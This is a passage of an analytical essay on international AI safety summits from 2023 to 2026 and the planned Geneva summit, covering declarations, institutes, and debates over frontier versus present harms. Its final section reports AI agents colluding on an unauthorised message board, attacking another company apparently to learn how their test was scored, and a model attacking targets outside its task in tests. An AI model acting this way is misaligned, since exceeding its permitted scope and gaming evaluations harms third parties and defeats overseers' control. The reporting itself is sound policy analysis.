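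Vance also promised to keep AI free of "ideological bias". He meant a political slant in what chatbots tell people, which is a different problem from a lender's software treating women worse than men. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. In the 2023 dispute over Bletchley, the unions and rights groups had been just as suspicious of the big developers, but they had concluded that governments should regulate the companies more firmly, whereas Vance wanted less regulation.

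The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement (Business Standard, 2025). Of the 27 countries behind the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 signed in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also did not sign. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, signed in Paris.

The US government did not publish a detailed reason for declining to sign the Paris statement. Judging by Vance's speech, the likely reason is that an administration hostile to regulation and to diversity programmes did not want to endorse "inclusive and sustainable" AI under a plan for more international governance.

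A British government spokesperson gave a more specific explanation, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The criticism about national security is fair and fits the priorities Britain had held since 2023. The one about governance is less convincing, because Britain had signed two earlier declarations that were hardly clearer on the subject.

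Governments normally find it easy to sign vague texts that bind nobody, and Britain could have signed this one and issued its own note about security. The wish to stay close to Washington therefore probably played some part in its refusal. Downing Street denied this, saying it did not know the American reasons. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States. That is one politician's opinion, and no document has settled the matter.

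### Complaints from both sides

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the same words unions and campaigners had used about Bletchley. He thought that AI systems might match a country of brilliant people within two or three years, and that governments had not responded urgently enough. He wanted them to focus more on misuse by criminals and terrorists, on systems that act dangerously on their own, and on whether democracies would stay ahead in AI.

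Amodei also warned of economic upheaval, including in the labour market, which was the one concern on his list that the unions shared. Anthropic would benefit if governments believed his forecast about the power of its products. But he was also asking them to check whether developers kept their safety promises, which would burden Anthropic as well as other developers.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made similar complaints, as did David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who works on AI ethics and is not usually counted among those who worry mainly about extinction. The closing statement supports their complaints, since it does not mention the severe risks the governments had described in some detail nine months earlier.

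Rights groups were unhappy for other reasons. Days before the summit, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and dozens of other organisations launched Hiatus, a coalition to resist the spread of AI into every part of life. They objected that governments were promoting AI for the sake of industry, at the expense of social rights and the environment, and the investment announcements did much to support this objection.

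These complaints are compatible. France shifted attention from frontier risk to work as a policy issue and public-interest AI, but it gave far more attention to investors.

### The renaming of the British institute

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

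In November 2023 ministers had included bias and misinformation in the institute's remit, and critics had mostly wanted them to widen it further. Ministers had now narrowed it, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had given them some credit for broadening the Bletchley agenda, was deeply concerned that they had cut bias so explicitly.

The new list also included present harms, since criminals already use AI for fraud and to make sexual images of children. The government had dropped some present harms and emphasised others. In practice, the institute also kept studying AI's effects on society. It later measured how far political chatbots can change people's opinions, and in December 2025 it reported that nearly one in ten people in the UK used AI for emotional purposes every week.

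Kyle presented the change as a clearer statement of what the institute already did, and its early strength had been in security. That does not explain why the government mentioned freedom of speech, which had never been much of the institute's work. Free speech was one of Vance's favourite subjects, and he had attacked European governments over it in Munich that same day. The timing and wording reasonably suggest that the government was trying to reassure Washington, though ministers never gave that as their reason.

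## What did the New Delhi summit put first, and what is planned for Geneva?

India, which hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, put development first. The organisers focused mainly on how poorer countries could get access to AI and use it, and the closing declaration that governments endorsed did not contain the word "safety". Switzerland plans to divide the June 2027 summit in Geneva between prosperity and trust. Since the AI incidents of summer 2026, Swiss MPs have pressed for more attention to frontier risk at the summit, and several governments have taken up the subject elsewhere.

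### Sutras and chakras

The Indian government called its event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around three "sutras": people, planet and progress. Seven "chakras", or pillars, came under these, each with a working group: economic growth, access to resources such as computing power, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, skills, science, and energy-efficient systems. Safe and trusted AI was therefore one subject of seven, whereas half the roundtables at Bletchley had been about risks.

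Delegations came from more than 100 countries, with over 20 national leaders and about 60 ministers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended. The accompanying exhibition had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and the organisers kept it open for an extra day because of high demand.

Like the earlier hosts, India had its own industry to promote. Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, launched new language models during the week. The government already offered 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and announced plans to add more than 20,000. Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion by 2030 on bringing AI to lower-income countries.

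There is still a serious argument for putting access first, because a country with little computing power and few datasets in its own languages depends on systems that foreign companies built for other people and has little influence over how those systems fail.

### The declaration

Reported totals of endorsers differ. The Indian public broadcaster reported 88 on 21 February in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke this down into 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, so a few governments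 or organisations probably joined late.

The 89 include 12 African countries, compared with three at Bletchley, as well as China, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Those five were unlikely to all accept a text that required much of anyone, and this one requires little. The governments use the word "voluntary" ten times and mostly just "take note" of projects such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a set of principles on retraining.

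Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Britain had criticized the Paris statement on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text is no clearer on the first and does not mention the second. This makes it look more likely that Britain refused to sign in Paris partly to stay close to Washington.

Two changes of wording may have helped to win American support for the declaration. The working group on "safe and trusted AI" became a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "access for social empowerment". This is an inference from the fact that President Trump's administration had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name and disliked inclusion programmes. The declaration also omits the words "risk", "bias" and "human rights".

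In the section on security, the governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. A small bank in Nepal could in principle use it to check a loan-scoring model for unfairness, if someone adds a suitable test.

The outcome closest to the critics' concern about bias was a separate voluntary commitment. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that organisations and governments would work together on datasets and tests for under-represented languages and cultures. A chatbot might give sound medical advice in English but poor advice in Tamil, and testing it only in English would not reveal the problem.

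The table compares the texts from the four summits. For Seoul, it combines the leaders' declaration with the longer statement ministers agreed the next day.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated theme | Safety, especially of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Sharing AI's benefits ("Welfare for all") |
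| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD by name; 91 in a later count |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, as "severe" risks, in the ministers' statement | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | No | No |
| Work | Yes, as one area where AI is in use | Yes, mostly retraining | Yes, including talks between unions and employers | Yes, skills and retraining |
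| Environment | Only as a field where AI could help | Yes, sustainable technology and low-power chips | Yes, including AI's energy use | Yes, AI's demands on energy and natural resources |
| Civil-society participation | Yes, as one of the groups that must work together | Promise to include "international stakeholders" | Yes, among those attending | No, only "multistakeholder" cooperation |

Only the Bletchley Declaration mentions bias, even though campaigners attacked that summit for neglecting present harms. At later summits, governments widened the agenda mostly by adding skills, energy and access to AI. These are easier for a government to endorse than a finding that employers, lenders or police are treating people unfairly.

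### Who had a say in New Delhi?

India invited public comments in June 2025, eight months before the summit, so outsiders had a chance to affect the themes. Large crowds at the exhibition do not show that visitors influenced the declaration. The clearest complaint was about rank, and an analysis in Tech Policy Press, an American publication on technology and democracy, argued that the leaders' plenary and a roundtable for chief executives gave "multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments". Unions, human rights defenders and the rest of civil society had no comparable platform. Both meetings took place on 19 February, when the organisers closed the venue to the public, including people who had registered for that day, because Prime Minister Narendra Modi was visiting.

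A few groups had better access to decision-makers at Bletchley, where some joined the leaders on the second day and outside researchers chaired several roundtables. Campaigners could attend a far bigger event in New Delhi, but apparently had no better access. This complaint is one critic's reading of the programme, though, and some of the working groups may have been more open than the plenary.

The governments of poorer countries gained more. One of them set the agenda, and many more endorsed the result. But a Kenyan minister does not automatically speak for Kenyan workers or for people harmed by AI systems, just as Michelle Donelan did not speak for the TUC.

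Some of these governments, including Barbados, are not among the 89 named endorsers of the New Delhi declaration. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small states often had no say in rules that affect them. It also reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI before. Just over 170 countries attended, so by his count about 60 had taken part in one before, fewer than had endorsed the declaration in February. He may not have counted countries that had only endorsed the declaration without joining a discussion.

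### The scientific report changes its scope

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley eventually focused more on frontier risk, even as the summits focused on it less. All three editions, led by Yoshua Bengio, divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the spread of AI through society.

The interim edition came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and was already broader than the report on frontier AI commissioned at Bletchley. The malicious uses it covered were fake content, disinformation, cyberattacks and science that could help someone make a weapon. The malfunctions were faulty products, bias and loss of control. The systemic risks included threats to jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment, as well as the gap between rich and poor countries and the dominance of a few companies.

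The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025 and kept nearly all of this. It covered biological and chemical attacks more directly and added a section on models that anyone can download. Both editions contained more on bias and jobs than anything the governments agreed at Seoul.

The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026 for the New Delhi summit, was narrower in most respects. It dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries, but kept its coverage of jobs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It added a section on human autonomy, which covers people who rely on AI so heavily that they stop checking its answers and people who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. It also gave more attention to criminal uses such as scams and sexual deepfakes,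 which are present harms.

The writers said they were concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, would consider a broader range. British officials had used the same argument in September 2023 to leave bias to other forums. The argument was somewhat stronger in 2026, because the UN panel was at least a scientific body with a mandate to study AI as a whole. But the panel was only months old and could not yet fill the gap. By November it had produced a paper on the value of testing models in local languages, which is a promising sign.

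The timing was still awkward, because the edition had just lost its section on access for poorer countries, which delegates went to New Delhi to discuss. Time magazine also reported that the United States had withheld its support from the 2026 edition, so narrowing the scope had not won over the country with the most frontier developers.

### What Switzerland has planned

The Geneva summit will take place at Palexpo, a conference centre, on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that it will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual event where a UN agency shows practical uses of AI.

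The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Council, which is Switzerland's government, set two priorities in August: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, in charge of carrying this out, and estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

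Swiss officials had national reasons for wanting the summit too. In a planning paper, the department and office responsible for communications argued that the summit would strengthen Geneva during a crisis for international organisations (UVEK/BAKOM, 2026). They also wanted to draw attention to Swiss work on AI, including a language model that the country's two federal technology institutes were training.

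Human rights have become less prominent in the plans. In November 2025, *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (S-GE, 2025), from the country's export promotion agency, listed human rights and fundamental rights as one focus. The Federal Council's August announcement does not mention them. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, and he warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. His concerns are much closer to those of the 2023 open letter than to those of the Bletchley scope document. But according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries, so his list is not necessarily the agenda for Geneva.

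In the same speech he called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes and said the UN should set an example. The promise to civil society at his own summit is vaguer. The Swiss Federal Council lists civil society last among the groups the event will bring together, after governments, international organisations, universities and business. It has not said how many places unions and rights groups will get, who will choose them, or whether they will see a draft of any declaration. The main practical complaints in 2023 were about these issues, and the Swiss still have time to address them.

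The government has gone further on corporate influence, promising that sponsors' money will not affect the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This rule is useful, but companies can still lobby ministers without being sponsors.

Outside groups have also made suggestions. In April 2026 a Swiss non-profit organised a roundtable, and ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports broad agreement that Switzerland should rely on its reputation as a trusted host and produce practical tools that people can still use after the summit. Participants also wanted AI infrastructure that outsiders can audit. Open tests for biased hiring software or dangerous biological knowledge would fit that description.

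### Is frontier risk back on the agenda?

The official priorities have not changed since OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Rösti had announced both priorities by early July 2026, shortly before the break-in, and the Federal Council confirmed them in August, when the break-in was public knowledge. The phrase "safe use" could cover such an incident, but it is broad enough to cover almost anything.

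Members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, have been more insistent. On 2 October, they demanded that the government put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Their motion would instruct the government to work at Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for independent testing.

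The government said in November that it was willing to accept the motion but gave no reasons, according to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council has yet to vote. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposed a separate motion for "international rules" on severe AI risks but partly shared its aim. Gerhard Andrey, a Green MP behind the successful proposal, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that ministers hesitated at first but then came to want a more ambitious summit. He has an interest in saying so, but the government's willingness to accept the motion supports his account.

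Even if the motion passes, Rösti may interpret it cautiously. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reports that he wants as little regulation as possible, with companies bearing much of the responsibility and the industry certifying firms with good practices. This is closer to Sunak's approach than to the enforceable rules that the unions wanted. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers in charge of AI instead of heads of state and government. Specialist ministers may be better at agreeing on technical standards, but they have less power to commit their governments.

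Other governments have not waited for Geneva. Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, reported in September that 22 heads of state and government wanted stricter international oversight of the most capable systems. On 9 November Macron, who had given frontier risk little space at his own summit, announced a call for independent testing for both misuse and loss of control. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI took part, according to Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell’AI* (2026), but the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

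The UN and Barbados then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, separate from the series that began at Bletchley. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the summit arose from concern about models that had hacked into websites and acted against their instructions. According to Gill, who was one of the organisers, these incidents thus brought frontier risk back to international summits. He also said that 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025, though not all of them will have been talking about frontier models.

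The Bridgetown hosts combined subjects that earlier summits had mostly separated. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants called for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control and for shared regional pools of processors so that every country has some computing power. Gill said that risks "do not arise only at the frontier", which is similar to what critics of Bletchley argued. Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. In her example, a frontier system acts out of control and harms an ordinary bank in a small country that has no such laboratory of its own.

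Guterres asked governments to agree a framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by about five months after the Geneva summit. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to secure the agreement. The hosts' call is a political appeal with no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it.

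## Was the focus on frontier risk a mistake?

Governments had returned to frontier risk by late 2026, but that does not settle whether Sunak was right to build the first summit around it. Critics said that talk of catastrophe distracted from people AI was already harming, and that the forums he relied on were not dealing with those harms. They also said that "frontier" was a bad way to choose which systems to discuss, and that the focus suited the largest developers.

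### Distraction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from articles and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards future dangers, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. According to the argument, these effects together draw effort away from the harm AI does now.

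They found these claims largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment more simply. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a side in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

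Their evidence about legislation is American, but British evidence supports the argument better. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described its promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little even about recent systems such as ChatGPT. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

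The effect on public opinion is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone much the same across subjects.

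Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. By the June experiment, they were rating each on how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both February and June. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they slightly increased it. In June, even people who had read about catastrophe thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

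One result went the other way. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, so it was probably due to chance. But only the May experiment included British participants, and nobody repeated it with them.

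Hoes's summary is more cautious than the paper's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

We can't infer much about ministers from this. A survey respondent can rate every danger ten out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a minister has a fixed budget and a summit has two days. An article in The Wire Science argued similarly that people can in theory attend to both kinds of risk but "in practice, money and attention are finite". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

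Ministers were probably not following public opinion when they chose to focus on frontier risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. An agenda based on public concerns would probably have been closer to the unions' letter.

Budgets are better evidence. Sunak's government gave its taskforce £100 million, and in February 2024 it offered Britain's existing regulators a combined £10 million to prepare for AI. The gap shows a large difference in priorities, but not that frontier risk took money from the regulators. If safety research displaced anything, it was the taskforce's original plans for infrastructure and public services. The trade-off in time is clearer, because the summit's agenda had a fixed length.

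AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, has a more philosophical objection. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory inform each other. They think this breaks down under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Under that view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by everyone who might ever live, outweighs any present injustice. They add that the 1% would come from polling experts about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by tossing a coin many times.

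This is a good objection to longtermism but a weaker one to the summit. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is 80 million expected deaths, so the risk would deserve attention even if we ignored future generations. The UK government also based its case for urgency on models that companies might release soon. But the doubt about where the 1% comes from remains even if we count only people now alive.

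Müller and Spielkamp also connect present harms to future risks, which the letter to Sunak did not do. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which would then cooperate less well and fail to deal with existential threats. They admit that this needs research. Even so, it gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to care about present harms such as a biased benefits system.

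### What the other forums delivered

The government's main defence was that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues support this defence by pointing to climate summits, which concentrate on warming because it is a global problem and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. The comparison works for an engineered virus but less well for software, since a company can use the same program to dismiss drivers in London and Amsterdam.

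Among those bodies, the OECD updated its AI principles in May 2024, but as of 2026 they are still only a recommendation. The Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD's work in July 2024. The G7 leaders agreed principles and a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, the day the unions published their letter. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, the principles build on the OECD's and the code is for developers of advanced AI systems. Officials had named the G7 process as one of the places for dealing with wider harms, but its code covered much the same companies as the summit and would not help someone a bank had turned down using a simple scoring model.

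The Council of Europe went furthest, with a convention on AI, human rights and democracy that opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier "soft law" because the convention legally binds the states that ratify it. Britain, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day.

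But the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The heading "A global framework in place" in a Council of Europe leaflet is therefore premature.

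Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. The first is that a government can claim credit as soon as it signs, while ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new national rules. The second is that once the treaty takes effect, a conference of its members will begin to interpret it and monitor what governments do, though the conference won't be a court and can't impose penalties.

Even if the convention came into force, it would be less strict for companies than for public bodies. The Council of Europe's text requires each government to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but lets it choose how to address the risks from other companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies as well, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". British ratification would therefore do more to protect people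 when public bodies use AI, for example to decide benefit claims, than when private companies use it, for example to decide loan applications.

On domestic policy, the government had pointed to its white paper. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, objected at the time that it "makes no regulatory changes". In February 2026, Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, but none dedicated to it. It also reported on a parliamentary hearing that month with the equality, data protection and communications regulators, and said that regulators needed more money and closer cooperation to deal with AI's harms to human rights.

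So the division of labour mostly failed on the side meant to handle present harms. The strongest new rules came from the EU's AI Act, whose duties on credit scoring have yet to start.

Bletchley would not necessarily have done better. The summit's own commitments were voluntary, and 28 countries, including China, were never going to agree on enforceable discrimination rules in two days. The fairer complaint is that Sunak's government told people worried about bias to look elsewhere, then never wrote the white paper's principles into law. The Labour government that replaced it hasn't done so either, and had still not ratified the convention two years after signing it.

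Just after the summit, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, also suggested an easy compromise in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall, 2023). She proposed that the Seoul and Paris summits reserve time to question the technology giants about safety problems already affecting communities. She was not asking governments to drop frontier risk. Later hosts widened the agenda, but mostly to other subjects.

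### The moving frontier

Two of Andrew Strait's colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute developed his complaint that "frontier" was a moving target. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier, and that some people in the industry claimed no model then in use qualified. They welcomed more research on the newest systems but thought the frontier "a poor target for regulation".

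They also argued that a system's danger depends on where people use it as well as how powerful it is. An old model that a council uses to assess families could do more damage than a new one that never leaves the laboratory.

Some harms come from making the models. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, cites workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT. This was a present harm caused by a frontier product, but it fell outside the summit's main subjects, which were misuse and loss of control.

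Lawmakers can address Strait's objection that the frontier keeps moving by setting a threshold that doesn't change when better models appear. Biden's executive order required developers to report to the government if they trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. CSIS notes that the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Such thresholds don't address his colleagues' second point, because a regulator can't tell from the computing power used in training whether a council will use the model to assess families.

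The best argument for a narrow scope is that it gave China and the United States something they could discuss together. CSIS thought agreement on biological weapons should be fairly easy, on the grounds that every country at Bletchley had joined the treaty that bans them. In fact Israel had not, though China and the United States had. The discussion of cyberattacks seems to have been limited to criminals and other non-state groups, although much of Washington's concern was about China itself. A session on how governments use facial recognition would presumably have been harder to hold with Chinese officials present.

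Gill wrote *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. He judged that Sunak had withstood any controversy over China's presence and achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". He thought that two weeks earlier, these results would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible.

The diplomatic case is only half convincing. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which included passages on bias, privacy and human rights, and both later endorsed the much broader text in New Delhi. Breadth did not stop them from signing, provided the text asked little of them. The narrow scope probably did help turn general worry into a programme of tests and research. But China had no part in the agreement on testing, so the summit's most practical result did not depend on a subject that both powers could accept.

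Taken together, this suggests that "frontier" was a reasonable label for a two-day conversation and would be a bad one for a law.

### What the companies gained

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the boldest charge of corporate influence. For decades, he writes, tobacco companies and others fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm and calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, found a new method. They talked up enormous future dangers so that present ones looked small and only the developers seemed able to cope. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 and then did not pause. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the American companies'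 voluntary rules.

The sequence of events is suggestive, but he only infers the motive from it. The outcome in Europe also fits his theory badly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful models, including the companies that had raised the alarm.

Plenty of evidence shows that the companies had access. The Citizens, the group behind the advertisements aimed at Bletchley delegates, investigated the people around the Frontier AI Taskforce and called it "riddled with conflicts of interest". Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in Matt Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Google had given about $10 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute, since 2016. Ministers should have expected questions about such links, but The Citizens does not identify a decision that any of these people changed to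 suit a company. Bengio had also signed the letter calling for a pause, which seems unlikely to have served Google's interests.

Marsh notes that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for civil society groups working on AI spends roughly €2 million a year on advocacy. The first figure covers lobbying on every subject and the second covers a single fund, so the true gap is smaller, though surely still large. The companies have also kept their access to government. Open Rights Group complains in *Rights vulnerability* (2026) that British ministers are meeting the big companies while harder discussions about accountability do not appear to be taking place.

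No evidence has come to light that companies changed policy at Bletchley, such as a clause that officials deleted after a company objected. The decision that suited developers best, to avoid early legislation, came before Sunak met the three chief executives.

The closest thing to evidence that AI companies shaped the summit's focus is its vocabulary. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI coined "frontier AI" in a paper of 6 July 2023, and the government renamed its taskforce two months later. Officials acknowledged that their definition built on others used by "various civil society and corporate actors". But the July paper, whose writers included academics and policy researchers from outside OpenAI, also called for compulsory safety standards and discussed licensing developers, and Sunak's government adopted the term without those rules.

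The focus suited some companies better than others. According to CSIS, delegates' doubts about models that anyone can download were directed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. Companies that did not offer their models for download, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had less to fear from that discussion. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that many predictions about its future were speculative. He may well have believed this, but the argument was commercially useful to Meta, just as warnings of catastrophe may have been useful to its rivals.

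### Were the risks remote?

The unions and campaigners described the existential risks of frontier AI as "remote", which could mean far off or unlikely. The events of 2026 are mostly relevant to whether the risks are far off.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's report says the company didn't work out that the agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR, the successor to the taskforce's 2023 partner ARC Evals, investigated the attack. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

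In September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on the company's own scale. It released the model anyway, but set the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests. A company's rating of its own product deserves some caution, since a frightening rating can also advertise how capable the product is.

The British institute's results are harder to dismiss because its testers did not work for OpenAI. Later that month, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In nearly three in ten simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model did so in about one in sixteen runs. No real company was harmed in the tests.

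All this supports the officials' choice of misuse and loss of control as subjects in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face came less than three years after the letter, which is a short time by the standards of government. Clifford expected much more dangerous models in 2024, which was too early, since no comparable incident became public that year. But he was right that governments would want to be able to test such models before they arrived.

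The same events are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but the company moved to contain them once it knew, and no deaths were reported. Skill at hacking is also poor evidence of skill at making a pathogen. The signatories can fairly say that existential risk is still unproven. But "remote" is now a poor description of what delegates came to Bletchley to discuss, which included cyberattacks.

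The attack also supports part of the critics' case. OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to several governments, but these did not stop its agents from breaking into another company. In 2023 the rights groups at the summit had asked for independent testing required by law and clear liability rules. Both measures now look at least as relevant to a runaway agent as to a hiring tool.

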